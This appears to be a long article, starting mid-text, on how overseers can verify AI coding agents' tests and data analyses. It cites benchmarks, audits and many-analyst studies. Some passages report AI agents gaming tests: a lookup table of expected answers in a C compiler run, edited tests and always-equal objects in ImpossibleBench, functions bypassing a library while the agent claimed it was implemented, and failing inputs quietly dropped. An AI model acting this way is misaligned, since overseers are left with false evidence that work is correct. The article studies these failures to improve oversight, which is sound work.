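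Of the agent's tests, 78% checked a property stated in documentation, and another 14% checked one stated in the code. So these results may not carry over to a program an agent has just written, where the only documentation may come from the same agent.

Naziri and colleagues also found that the finished tests can leave out what the agent discovered. In one PyTorch session, the agent reported a failure but then stopped generating the inputs that caused it, so its final test passed. An overseer should read the agent's reports as well as the test results.

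### How many bugs do the agents miss?

Neither study could measure recall, because nobody knows how many bugs NumPy or PostgreSQL contains. To measure recall, researchers have to plant the bugs themselves.

But planted bugs are no good for estimating precision, the share of alarms that are real, because precision depends on how common bugs are. Suppose an agent's tests fail on 80% of faulty functions and 5% of correct ones. If 50 of 100 functions are faulty, the tests raise on average 40 real alarms and 2.5 false ones, so 94% of the alarms are real. If only 2 of the 100 are faulty, the same tests raise on average 1.6 real alarms and 4.9 false ones, so 25% are real. A benchmark full of planted bugs would therefore make the alarms look far more reliable than they would be on mature software with few bugs.

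Jing and colleagues measured agents' recall with PBT-Bench, which contains 365 planted bugs in 40 Python libraries. The libraries' own tests miss all of these bugs, and the agents had to find them using the documentation. When agents were explicitly told to write property tests, recall ranged from 42% for Grok 4.1 Fast to 83% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Claude Opus 5 has since found 88% of the bugs. Recall would probably be lower on ordinary bugs, since Jing and colleagues chose only bugs that a property test can detect.

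The instructions greatly affected how many bugs some models found. When Jing and colleagues asked only for a test that fails on the current code, Claude Opus 4.8 found 39% of the bugs, usually stopping after the first. When they told it to use Hypothesis and test everything in the documentation, it found 81%. So an overseer should ask for tests of the whole specification, and should not take one bug as a sign that the agent has searched thoroughly.

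Different models missed different bugs, but on this benchmark, giving the same strong model a different task helped more than adding other models. Sonnet 4.6 with the property-testing instructions found 317 bugs in at least two of three runs, while eight models using both sets of instructions found 363 between them. Running Sonnet 4.6 again with the more open-ended instructions found 30 of the 46 extra bugs, and the other models added the remaining 16.

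### A fresh context or a different model?

Sion and April tested more directly how separate a test writer should be from the builder. They preregistered their main hypotheses and methods. Claude Sonnet 5.5 built three services, which handled documents and payments, room bookings, and equipment loans. The verifier was either the same model or OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and it worked in a fresh context.

To compare the tests, the researchers ran them on versions of the services with 46 planted faults, and repeated the experiment five times for each service:

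| Test writer | What it worked from | Planted faults detected |
|---|---|---|
| Builder | Specification, visible tests and its own code | 85.1% |
| Same model, fresh context | Specification | 90.6% |
| Same model, fresh context | Specification and code together | 93.7% |
| Same model, fresh context | Specification first, then code | 95.4% |
| GPT-5.5, fresh context | Specification first, then code | 85.1% |

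The verifier that read the specification first and the code second detected 11 of the faults more often than the builder did, one less often, and the other 34 equally often. This result would be unlikely if the two sets of tests were equally good (p = 0.006). But the verifier had no advantage on the equipment-loan service, where the builder and the same-model verifiers all detected the same 14 of 15 faults.

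The fresh context may not explain all of the improvement. The verifier's only job was testing, and once it had seen the code, it also received up to six mutants that its tests had missed and could write new tests for them. The builder had no such help. Since Opus 4.8's recall on PBT-Bench doubled with better instructions, the builder might also have written much better tests if the researchers had given it the same extra work. The experiment didn't test this.

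GPT-5.5's result is also hard to interpret because the model may have been less capable than Claude Sonnet 5.5 at this task, and it used only a little over half as many tokens (the units of text that models process) for verification. Sion and April acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of changing provider from that of changing capability.

A more important limit is that the builder's programs were all correct, so the only flaw in its tests was what they left out. A second attempt by the same model can fill such gaps, but it may be much less useful when the model has misunderstood the specification, because a fresh context doesn't remove a misconception acquired in training. A different model should help most in that case, as it did when Nogueira and colleagues compared separately written programs. For most work, it seems sensible to start with a strong model in a fresh context,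 working from the original specification. When a mistake would be serious, a second strong model from another provider is worth adding, even though this experiment found no benefit from one.

The verifier also helped by raising a question that the specification left open. Sion and April had deliberately left five such points in the document service's specification, including whether the service should treat capital and small letters as the same outside the basic English alphabet. The same-model verifier asked about this in four of five runs when it had only the specification. The builder and GPT-5.5 never did. An overseer can answer such a question in a minute, before two agents settle on the same wrong guess.

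### When the tests are wrong

AI-written tests also need checking, and so does the software that runs them. After the experiment, Sion and April found that their test-running software had called every test without inputs. Many of the verifiers' tests were meant to run several times with different inputs, so they crashed on every program, including the correct reference. These crashes accounted for 282 of the 323 tests that they had first counted as wrong. In one run, the builder worked out why these tests were failing and left its correct code alone.

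Under the most thorough same-model arrangement, the rule that blocks a program whenever any test fails would have stopped 14 of the 15 correct programs before the correction and eight after it. Some of the remaining tests required behaviour that the specification left open, such as accepting passwords with characters that a computer cannot encode.

The share of wrong tests did not predict how many programs the rule would block. GPT-5.5 had the highest share, at 2.3%, but after the correction its tests would not have blocked any programs. Perhaps the builder could pass GPT-5.5's wrong tests without breaking the specification. It would be better to have the builder dispute tests it considers wrong by citing the specification, and have the overseer decide. These results don't show how often the rule would have blocked a faulty program, because none of the programs were faulty.

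### Properties from the specification

Agents that read the specification before the code seem to find different bugs, as well as more of them. *Spec-Driven PBT* (Shukla, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) compared two agents on 25 applications that other AI agents had built from detailed requirements documents. One agent took its properties from the code, as in Maaz and colleagues' method. The other wrote a list of properties in plain language using only the requirements, then read the code to find inputs that might violate them. Both used Claude Opus 5.

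| | Properties from the code | Requirements first, then code |
|---|---|---|
| Tests written | 1,384 | 566 |
| Probable bugs found | 113 | 126 |
| Found by this agent only | 43 | 56 |

The agents found 70 bugs in common. Of the bugs that only the code-based agent found, 49% involved badly handled inputs, such as a shopping cart that crashed when the quantity was not a valid number. Of those that only the other agent found, 61% involved wrong calculations or mistakes in how the application tracked events.

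In a photo-sharing application, for example, following a public account was supposed to take effect immediately. But if a user had asked to follow an account while it was private and the account then became public, trying to follow it again left the user waiting for approval. The code handled old requests consistently, so nothing in it suggested that this was wrong.

Another Claude Opus 5 agent judged which failures were real bugs, without knowing which method had produced them. The researchers checked 25 of its decisions by hand and agreed with all 25, but the totals are estimates. The two agents' instructions also differed in other ways, so the source of the properties may not explain the whole difference. In a separate comparison with more closely matched instructions, an agent that took its properties only from the requirements found fewer bugs than one that used only the code. Overseers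 with enough time should therefore use both sources, starting with the requirements.

The order matters most when two parts of a program disagree. In a chat application, members with permission to remove others were supposed to be able to remove anyone who did not outrank them. The server correctly let them remove someone of equal rank, but the interface hid the button. Both agents noticed the conflict. The agent that had started from the code proposed changing the server to match the interface, which would have made its test pass but broken the requirement. The agent that had started from the requirements proposed correcting the button.

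## Why does wrong code pass its tests?

An agent can often make a test pass without meeting the requirement behind it, as the proposed change to the chat server would have done. Wrong code passes for three main reasons. The tests may not cover the faulty behaviour, the agent may have fitted its code to the tests, or the requirement may be hard to express as a test, as with security or ease of maintenance.

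### Behaviour that the tests leave out

Benchmarks offer good evidence on weak tests because researchers can re-examine the programs that passed. EvalPlus, a 2023 project, did this for the short Python tasks in HumanEval and MBPP, using up to 80 times as many tests. Sion and April note that models' measured success fell substantially.

Researchers have since audited SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks based on problems that people reported in 12 open-source Python projects. For each task, the agent receives the report and the code as it was at the time, and writes a patch (a set of changes to the code). A computer then runs tests that the agent has not seen, including those that came with the original human fix.

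In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) examined the accepted patches of three agents. The benchmark ran only the test files that the human fix had changed. When the researchers ran all of each project's tests, 7.8% of the accepted patches failed on average. They also had a language model write tests to distinguish each accepted patch from the human fix, and 29.6% of the patches behaved differently from the fix. A difference is not necessarily an error, so they inspected 77 of these patches by hand and judged 28.6% of them certainly wrong. They estimate that about 11% of all the accepted patches were wrong.

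One of the wrong patches was for SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics. With automatic evaluation switched off, creating the point (1, 2) caused an error about imaginary coordinates, although the point has none. The human fix corrected the faulty check for imaginary numbers. The agent's patch skipped the check whenever evaluation was off, which removed the error but also let SymPy accept points with imaginary coordinates.

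In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) searched harder for such errors. They had language models write tests for the parts of the code that the human fix affected. The models also wrote wrong patches that passed every existing test, and then wrote further tests to reject those patches. The new tests rejected 2,184 (about 20%) of the 11,041 accepted patches from the 30 highest-scoring agents. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. An earlier set of extra tests had lowered it by only one percentage point, so the number of errors an audit finds depends heavily on the quality of its tests.

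In one task, agents had to change how Django, a framework for building websites, passes a database password to another program. The password must be passed as text, and the human-written fix converts it to text first. The original test used only a password that was already text, so 25 patches passed without doing the conversion. Those patches would fail if the password were stored as a number.

The 20% figure may be somewhat too high, because new tests can also require details of the human fix that were not part of the task. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) points out that Yu and colleagues found such tests in 53 of the 500 tasks and revised or removed them before the main evaluation. If they missed any, some of the patches they counted as wrong may be correct.

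### Tests that reject correct code

The benchmark's original tests could also be too strict, which was one of two reasons OpenAI gave in February 2026 for no longer reporting results on SWE-bench Verified. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI reports that experienced engineers reviewed 138 tasks that the model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in the tests or the description in 59.4% of these tasks, about 16% of the whole benchmark.

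In one task, the tests called a function named `get_annotation`. The human fix had introduced that name, but the task description didn't mention it, so an agent that solved the problem with a differently named function failed. In another task, the tests covered three problems that the human fix had addressed, but the description mentioned only one.

The other reason was that models had seen some of the answers in training. GPT-5.2 reproduced one of the human fixes exactly when given a short hint. It also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of these, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't call for, and the model's reasoning showed that it had learned of the parameter from Django's release notes. A model that saw the fix in training can therefore pass an unfair test that a better programmer who hasn't seen it would fail.

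OpenAI first recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. Some have overly strict tests or incomplete descriptions, and others have tests weak enough for unfinished work to pass. The best models passed 80.3% of the tasks, so they must have passed some of the broken ones.

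*Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) used Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol to look for overly strict tests. The models read each task's description and tests, and judged whether every reasonable correct fix would pass. On tasks whose tests were already known to be either fair or overly strict, the two models jointly flagged 89% of the overly strict ones and only 4% of the fair ones. They flagged 23% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 35% of those in SWE-bench Pro.

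One flagged task involved a date-entry form that crashed when someone entered a very large year. The request was to stop the crash, but the test also required the form to return the exact text "0-0-0". Claude Opus 5.5 loosened the flagged tests in SWE-bench Verified, and 61% of 2,186 patches that had failed them then passed. Some of these patches may still be wrong, because a looser test can let errors through. When the researchers had the model loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the failed patches also passed.

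SWE-bench Verified therefore gives agents too much credit on some tasks and too little on others. Yu and colleagues' tests lowered the leading agent's score by 16.6 points. Counting Aggarwal and Hu's regraded patches as correct would raise each of the top 30 scores by about 7 to 12 points. An overseer who goes through the request phrase by phrase to find gaps in the tests can also look for tests that match nothing in the request, since these may be too strict.

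### Trying until something passes

Passing a test is weaker evidence of correctness if the agent could see the result and try again. Suppose that each attempt produces a correct program with probability *c* and a wrong program that passes with probability *w*. If the agent keeps trying until a program passes, the chance that this program is wrong is

*w* / (*c* + *w*)

On an easy task with *c* = 60% and *w* = 2%, about 3% of the programs that pass are wrong. On a hard task with *c* = 1% and the same *w*, two thirds are wrong. A single attempt at the hard task has only a 2% chance of producing a wrong program that passes, but an agent with up to a hundred attempts has a 63% chance of delivering one, even if it never tailors its code to the tests. In practice, agents also change their code in response to failed tests, which can make wrong programs that pass more common.

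*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on 30 large programming tasks. Their reference implementations ranged from about 1,500 lines for a reader of the JSON data format to about 110,000 for an operating-system kernel. The visible tests checked one feature at a time. The hidden tests combined the same features, as users would, without adding new requirements. *SpecBench* tested Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, and the open-source agent OpenCode with several other models.

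Nearly all the agents' programs did well on the visible tests, but many did much worse on the hidden ones. Claude Code's programs scored an average of about 43 to 48 percentage points lower on the hidden tests, depending on the strategy for choosing which version to develop further. The gap was smaller for more capable models, but none eliminated it.

The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000. The gap that only one run in ten exceeded grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in program size. But size explained only about a fifth of the variation, so it only roughly predicts the gap for a particular program.

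One agent's database program passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the hidden ones. The agent had written separate code for joining tables, grouping rows and filtering the results, and each part worked alone. But the program failed when a query joined two tables and then grouped the rows by a column from the second, because the grouping code could not find that column.

In another run, Codex had to write a C compiler. It used the existing compiler GCC to work out what each visible test program should print, then stored the answers in a 2,900-line table. Its program looked up each test program in the table and produced code that printed the stored answer. This passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the run, Codex had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The software managing the attempts chose the lookup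 table because it had the higher visible score.

Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap "reward hacking", which means scoring well on a measure of success without achieving the intended goal. The term fits the lookup table better than the database. Deliberate tricks were rare, and many failures were in programs whose parts did not work together, which can happen because the task is hard. Making some tests of combined features visible reduced the gap on one database task from 35 points to 9, but increased it on the compiler task by 25 points. An overseer should therefore keep some tests hidden even after improving the visible ones.

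A gap between visible and hidden test results can also appear when nobody fitted the code to the visible tests. Zhao and colleagues ran the same tests on the C compiler from Carlini's project, which agents had developed separately. The compiler passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones. Most of the failures involved invalid programs that a compiler should reject, such as one that passes three values to a function that takes two. The tests used to develop the compiler had contained only valid programs.

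### When a test contradicts the request

When code passes a wrong test, it can be hard to tell whether the agent exploited the test or made an honest mistake. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) removes this ambiguity by changing the tests of existing benchmarks to contradict the task. Some changes alter one expected value, and others add a second test that requires a different result for the same input. The instructions forbid changing the tests and tell the agent to stop and explain if it finds a faulty one. An agent can therefore pass only by violating its instructions.

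On tasks adapted from SWE-bench, GPT-5 passed 76% of those with one changed value and 54% of those with two conflicting tests. On short programming problems with one changed value, it passed only 2.9%. The agents' methods included:

- editing the tests;
- returning an object that counted as equal to any expected value;
- counting how often a test had called the function, and giving a different answer each time;
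- recognising the test's input and returning the answer it wanted.

An overseer could prevent many of these passes with easy changes. On the short problems with conflicting tests, stricter instructions reduced GPT-5's rate from 92% to 1%. On the SWE-bench tasks, letting the agent stop and ask for human help reduced GPT-5's rate from 54% to 9%, but helped Claude Opus 4.1 much less. Making the tests read-only stopped agents from editing them, but not from using the other methods. Hiding the tests reduced the rate to nearly zero, but the agents also solved fewer of the original, fair tasks.

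Newer models have replaced all of these, so the rates are weak evidence about current agents. But the situation is realistic, since audits keep finding tests that require something nobody requested.

### Passing every test without delivering the product

The tests in ImpossibleBench were deliberately wrong, but in *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) found a related problem with correct tests. They asked GitHub's Copilot agent to rebuild a data table for web pages as a library (code that other programs can reuse). The specification was an existing version in a different web framework, so there was little doubt about how the table should behave.

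The researchers had 222 tests that operated the table on a demonstration page. In two of the three conditions, the agent could run these tests and see each test's name and whether it passed, but not its code. In one of those two, the instructions warned that the tests were an aid and not the goal. The researchers ran each condition three times with each of two models, then checked whether the page used the library for selecting, sorting, resizing and keyboard navigation.

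| Access to the tests | Model | Tests passed, out of 222 | Runs in which the page bypassed the library |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Claude Opus 4.7 | 165, 177, 189 | 0 of 3 |
| None | GPT-5.5 | 148, 166, 173 | 0 of 3 |
| Yes, with a warning | Claude Opus 4.7 | 222, 222, 222 | 0 of 3 |
| Yes, with a warning | GPT-5.5 | 161, 221, 222 | 2 of 3 |
| Yes, without the warning | Claude Opus 4.7 | 222, 222, 222 | 2 of 3 |
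| Yes, without the warning | GPT-5.5 | 221, 221, 222 | 3 of 3 |

Running the tests made the table's behaviour nearly perfect. The run that scored 161 had access to the tests but never ran them. In seven of the 12 runs with access, however, the agent put at least one of the four functions directly into the demonstration page. The library's own version was unused or missing, so anyone who installed the library would not get the behaviour the tests had checked.

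The researchers confirmed this by disabling the resizing code in the libraries. In one GPT-5.5 run, all 29 resizing tests still passed. In a Claude run that had also scored perfectly, 12 of them failed because the page used the library. Another GPT-5.5 run had no library, only a single file of 1,758 lines, although the agent reported that it had implemented the table with sorting, selection and resizing.

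The experiment had one task and three runs per combination, too few to show how often this happens. It does suggest a simple check, which is to use the product as its eventual users will. Ma and colleagues had to do this for the runs without access, where the agents had not built a page. They wrote their own pages around each library, so the tests could pass only if the library worked.

### Small tasks with precise requirements

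Agents don't always overfit visible tests. In Sion and April's experiment, every finished service passed the hidden tests, even though the builder could revise each one up to five times after seeing test results. In a pilot with 20 short tasks from EvalPlus, 19 programs passed, and the other failed a hidden test that required behaviour the task description didn't specify.

This is consistent with the other results. Each service was small and had ten requirements, and the model could evidently write correct versions, so *c* was high and wrong programs had few chances to pass instead. SpecBench's gaps were also smaller on smaller programs, and GPT-5 rarely found a way around the contradictory tests on short problems. Hidden tests are therefore probably most useful on large or difficult tasks.

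Researchers did not ask an agent to deceive anyone in any of these experiments, but a model trying to mislead its overseer would choose errors that the overseer's checks miss.

### Requirements that tests don't express

Maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, may reject a patch that behaves correctly, for example because it duplicates existing code or ignores the project's conventions. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers of three SWE-bench projects to review 296 AI-written patches. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each patch.

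Maintainers don't always agree about good code, so METR also gave them human patches that the projects had accepted years earlier. They approved only 68% of these. Even after adjusting for this, METR found that maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests.

Some rejections were for poor style or failure to follow the project's standards. Others were for patches that did not solve the problem or broke other code, which better tests might have caught. The result therefore reflects both missing tests and requirements that are hard to test. The agents also had only one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the problems. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which improved on Claude Opus 4 mainly in code quality, so current models may do considerably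 better.

The coding company Cognition has since made maintainers' standards part of a benchmark. In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) ask whether a maintainer would accept the agent's work. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the grading combines hidden tests with a maintainer's list of criteria covering correct behaviour, damage to existing features, style and the project's conventions.

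Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced stricter criteria, and a solution that fails an essential one scores zero. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5%, down from 54.6% on version 1.1, while Grok 4.7 fell from 47.6% to 28.6%, which widened the gap between them from 7 points to 16.9. The tasks also became larger, with reference solutions that change 89% more lines on average, so the stricter criteria may explain only part of the drop. The score is a weighted total of the criteria, not the share of solutions that maintainers would accept.

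Access to tests may make agents neglect such standards. Ma and colleagues found that in each of its three runs without access, Claude delivered 10 or 11 files of its own tests and the description file needed to publish the library, but in its six runs with access, it delivered neither. Future developers would want both, but leaving them out did not affect the score.

Security is different because many of its requirements are about what must never happen. Sion and April's document service, for example, had to let users read only their own documents. To check this thoroughly, a tester must try to reach another user's document directly and through lists, searches, later pages of results and exports. A test that the owner can open the document would pass even if other users could open it too.

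Suppose an agent writes a search function that inserts whatever the user types into a database command. The function finds the right documents in every ordinary search, so the functional tests pass. But someone who types part of a command might be able to read or delete everyone's documents. A tester can write a test for this attack only after thinking of it. So an overseer could ask a separate agent to list what an attacker might try, and to write tests for each item before reading the code.

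A patch for a security flaw also needs ordinary tests. *PatchBench* (2026) checks whether agents' patches stop the crash and whether the program still works properly on harmless inputs. On average, only 63.4% of patches passed the checks of normal behaviour. The most common failure was that the program ended in the wrong state. Without the check for this, the agents' apparent success rates would have been 4.7 to 11.3 percentage points higher.

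## How can a data analysis be checked when nobody knows the right result?

A data analysis usually starts from a question about the world, such as whether tutoring raises test scores. To answer it, the analyst has to decide which pupils to include, which scores to compare and how to handle absences. Experts can defend several options for each decision, and different options can lead to different results. The analysis may therefore have no single right output to check against, whereas a sorting program has one for each list of numbers.

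When two analyses give different results, the overseer has to find out whether one contains an error or both are sound answers to slightly different questions. This problem doesn't arise with two programs whose output is precisely specified, because if their outputs differ, at least one program is wrong.

### Errors without an error message

Suppose an agent has to compare the scores of pupils who had tutoring with the scores of those who did not:

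- **Tutored:** Ana 60, Ben 70, Cem 80.
- **Not tutored:** Dee 50, Eli 60, Fay 70. Gus missed the test.

The agent first joins the scores to a table of guardians by matching rows on the pupil's name. Cem has two guardians, so Cem now appears twice. The school's database also stores a missed test as 0, which the agent's code may treat as a score.

| Version of the analysis | Tutored average | Untutored average | Gap |
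|---|---|---|---|
| Each pupil counted once, Gus left out | 70 | 60 | 10 |
| Cem counted twice | 72.5 | 60 | 12.5 |
| Gus counted as scoring 0 | 70 | 45 | 25 |
| Both errors | 72.5 | 45 | 27.5 |

The code runs without a warning every time, and a reader who saw only the final gap would have no reason to doubt it. Counting the rows after the join reveals the duplicate, because there should still be seven, one for each pupil. The 0 is harder to notice because a pupil could really score 0.

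Another analyst might reasonably use Gus's score from last year, which was 40, instead of leaving him out. The untutored average is then 55 and the gap is 15. Both 10 and 15 are defensible answers, but 25 is a mistake.

### Twenty-nine teams, one dataset

In *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018) asked 29 teams of researchers whether football referees are more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned ones. Every team received the same data on 2,053 players and the referees they had played under during their careers.

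The results were odds ratios, which here compare the odds of a red card between players with the darkest and the lightest skin. A ratio of 1 means no difference. The teams' estimates ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31. Twenty teams found a statistically significant difference in the expected direction, and nine found no significant difference.

The full range of estimates makes the disagreement look larger than it was. The highest estimate was so imprecise that its 95% interval ran from 0.11 to 78.66. The middle 15 estimates all lay between 1.21 and 1.39. Still, a reader who saw only one team's report could have reached either conclusion.

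Much of the variation came from choices about which other factors to adjust for, and the 29 teams used 21 different combinations. The question could be read in more than one way. An analyst who only wants to know whether dark-skinned players receive more red cards need not adjust for a player's position, but one who wants to know whether referees are biased probably should, because players in some positions commit more fouls. Twenty of the teams adjusted for position.

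Other differences look more like errors. Ten teams had adjusted for a player's league or club, but the data listed only each player's current league and club, while the red cards came from his whole career. One team leader noticed that this adjustment might explain some of the non-significant results, and the organisers asked the ten teams to repeat their analyses without it. Two other teams reported very narrow intervals, 1.20 to 1.21 and 1.70 to 1.72, which do not overlap. Neither team's method accounted for the same player appearing in many rows, and ignoring this can make an estimate look far more precise than it is.

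The teams reviewed each other's methods, but their ratings of quality did not explain the spread in results. The analysts' expertise and prior beliefs did not readily explain it either.

### Nine programs, one set of instructions

Les Hatton studied the opposite situation, in which the analysts had almost no choices to make. Oil companies look for oil by recording sound waves that rock layers reflect and processing the recordings through a long series of calculations. Because the companies were rivals, they had written their software separately. *The T-Experiments* (Hatton, 1997) describes running the same recordings through nine of these packages. The 14 main steps had published mathematical definitions, and a 46-page document fixed every setting.

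Hatton compared the packages' results after each step:

| Point in the chain | Approximate spread between packages |
|---|---|
| After reading the data | 0.001% |
| Fourth comparison | 8% |
| Sixth to tenth comparisons | 30% to 100% |
| After a step that compresses the data | 20% |
| Final result, which geologists interpret | 100% |

Agreement between the packages fell from six significant figures to one, but geologists relied on two or three for some conclusions. Hatton warns that such differences could lead a company to drill a $20 million well in the wrong place. Running one package on different computers had preserved four figures, so hardware differences could not explain most of the loss. Disagreement grew by about 1% for every 4,000 lines of code, according to the original report of the experiment, quoted in It Will Never Work in Theory's *How Reliable is Scientific Software?* (2021).

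Several times, Hatton reported a discrepancy to a package's developers. Each time, they found a fault, and correcting it removed the discrepancy. No single package was the worst throughout, so dropping one package would not have solved the problem. The disagreement was two to seven times greater in 20 further steps with looser definitions, probably because differences in interpretation added to the programming errors.

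Comparing intermediate results was essential, because an overseer who looked only at the results after compression would have thought the packages agreed much more closely than they had a few steps earlier. Such comparisons also narrow down where a fault might be.

Hatton's packages date from the early 1990s, but statistical packages can still differ in ways that users did not choose and may not notice. According to the Big Muddy Blog (2026), the economist Scott Cunningham had Claude Code run the same analysis of hospital closures and homicide in six packages. Some versions of the analysis gave very different results because the packages handled a problem with the statistical weights differently and did not always make this clear.

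### AI analysts and their instructions

AI agents make it practical to repeat the football experiment with thousands of analysts. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) had agents run 4,946 analyses of three datasets: the football data, a trial of AI tools for programmers, and US election surveys. They used four models and specified the exact quantity to estimate. They also instructed the agents to adopt different personas, ranging from a sceptic to an analyst searching for any defensible support for the hypothesis.

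An AI auditor read the full record of each run and rejected a third of the runs. The remaining analyses still disagreed. On the survey data, some found a positive effect and others a negative one. The share of analyses supporting the hypothesis differed by 34 to 66 percentage points between the most sceptical persona and the one most determined to find support. Changing the model also shifted the results. The auditor rejected many of the most aggressive searches for support, which narrowed these differences but did not remove them.

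The auditor also missed some simple errors. In just under 1% of runs, the analyst reported support for the hypothesis when its own estimate contradicted it, or the reverse. The researchers caught these cases with a rule that compared the sign of the estimate with the prediction. An overseer should use such a rule wherever one exists, even if an AI has already reviewed the analysis.

Describing the hypothesis as plausible or implausible had a modest effect in that study. The effect was larger in Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, where each agent received a stated belief about one of four disputed questions, such as whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state. Every agent was instructed to be rigorous, and none was instructed to look for a particular answer. Each agent fitted 100 statistical models in ten rounds and chose one to report, which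 may have given the stated belief more chances to influence the result.

Agents with opposing beliefs obtained nearly the same results in the first round. Their results diverged as they decided what to try next, and diverged further with their final choices. For example, two agents on the immigration question found almost the same small negative effect. The agent with anti-immigration beliefs treated it as evidence, while the other attributed it to differences between countries and looked for a way to remove them. On that question, the average gap between the two sides was 72% as large as the gap between human researchers with opposing views.

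An AI reviewer passed 137 of the 160 reports, and a majority of human reviewers passed 31 of the 40 they examined. But the reviewers judged a summary of each method, not the code, so their approval is good evidence that the choices were defensible and little evidence about whether the code contained a silent error. Another agent had, however, audited the final scripts beforehand.

### How unusual is the reported analysis?

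A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no real effect. It assumes that the analyst would have used the same method whatever the data looked like, so it doesn't reflect how many other analyses the analyst could have reported.

Miao and colleagues propose a second number, the m-value, to describe this. Agents first produce many analyses of the same data, and reviewers remove those with major errors. Let T be the result of an analysis chosen at random from the rest. For a reported result t, the m-value is

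m = 2 × min{ P(T ≤ t), P(T ≥ t) }

The m-value is twice the share of analyses whose results are at least as extreme in the same direction. A small m-value means that few other analyses gave such an extreme result.

For the immigration question, agents produced 4,392 analyses that passed review. The researchers compared them by z-score, the estimated effect divided by its standard error. A z-score above about 2 or below about −2 usually counts as statistically significant. One human team had reported a z-score of −12.2, which gives a p-value of practically zero. The m-value of that result was 0.03, so only about 1.5% of the agents' analyses, or roughly 65, had a z-score of −12.2 or lower. The middle 95% of the agents' z-scores ranged from −5.3 to 2.9, which includes significant effects in both directions.

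If the human results had been typical of the agents' analyses, 5% of them would have had an m-value below 0.05. In fact, 13.5% did, as did 40% of the statistically significant ones. Miao and colleagues consider this consistent with researchers reporting selectively. It could also be because people use good methods that agents rarely try. About 20% of the human analyses used a type of model that none of the agents' analyses used.

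The m-value measures how unusual a result is, not how likely it is to be wrong. Suppose 99 of 100 agents count Gus as scoring 0 and report a gap of 25, while one leaves Gus out and reports 10. The result of 10 is the only defensible one, yet its m-value is 0.02. An overseer should therefore ask why the analyst made those choices rather than reject a result just because its m-value is small. The reference set for the immigration question cost about $100, which is affordable for an important decision.

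### When analysts start to agree

In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) studied whether AI analysts settle their differences after seeing each other's work. They had 150 Claude agents test six hypotheses about trading in a large US share fund from 2015 to 2024. Each agent estimated how much a quantity, such as trading volume, had changed per year. The width of the middle half of the estimates varied from 0.43 to 10.69 percentage points, depending on the hypothesis.

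Estimates for trading volume had the widest range. Agents that measured volume in dollars found that it grew 6.1% a year, while those that counted shares found that it fell 4.6%. Both can be right, because dollar volume can grow while fewer shares are traded if share prices rise. Among agents that used the same measure, the middle half of the estimates spanned at most 0.25 percentage points.

An overseer can try to separate errors from choices by grouping analyses that share the same recorded choices. Any disagreement within a group must then come from an error or an unrecorded choice. But the method doesn't always give a clear answer. For the hypothesis about market efficiency, no single choice explained more than 17% of the variation.

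The agents then received written reviews from other agents. Although 42% of them changed their measure, the spread of results stayed almost the same. Finally, they read the five top-rated reports. Among agents that used the same family of measures as those reports, the spread then fell by 80% to 99%.

This convergence is poor evidence that the agents found the right answer. On trading volume, 87% of the agents that first used dollars switched to counting shares, while 68% of those that first counted shares switched to dollars. If the reports had contained a good argument for one measure, most switches should have gone in one direction. Gao and Xiao conclude that the agents were largely imitating the reports. In Hatton's experiment, by contrast, correcting a specific fault made a discrepancy disappear. Such convergence is much more convincing, because someone can explain what was wrong before.

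Agents can also agree from the start because they share a habit. When Gao and Xiao gave the task to 35 OpenAI agents, 34 counted shares, so the range for volume was only 1.7 points, even though the question was just as ambiguous as before. Agreement can also come from a shared error. *Confident and Wrong* (2026) found that a coding agent's wrong repairs were nearly identical from run to run. An overseer should collect separate analyses before any agent sees another's work. Gao and Xiao had to isolate their agents because some had found and copied other agents' outputs in trial runs.

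### Checks that need no known answer

An overseer can test an analysis on cases where the right answer is known, even though the answer to the real question is not. The examples below use the tutoring study, but with hundreds of pupils in the school.

| Check | What should happen | An error it can reveal | An error it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant an effect of 5 points | The average estimate is 5 | Absences count as scores of 0 | The tutored pupils were already ahead |
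| Shuffle the labels | About 5% of shuffles look significant | Every pupil appears four times | The tutored pupils were already ahead |
| Analyse last year's scores | Tutoring appears to have no effect | The tutored pupils were already ahead | Tutored pupils also received other help this year |
| Divide all scores by ten | The gap becomes ten times smaller | The code ignores all scores below 20 | Absences count as scores of 0 |
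| Reorder the rows of one table | The result stays the same | The code matches tables line by line instead of by name | Some pupils appear twice |
| Recalculate from the raw files | The results match | The reported figure does not come from the data | Both programs misread the same column |

To plant an effect, the overseer has an agent build test data and run the complete analysis on it:

1. Randomly reassign the labels "tutored" and "not tutored", so that any real effect disappears.
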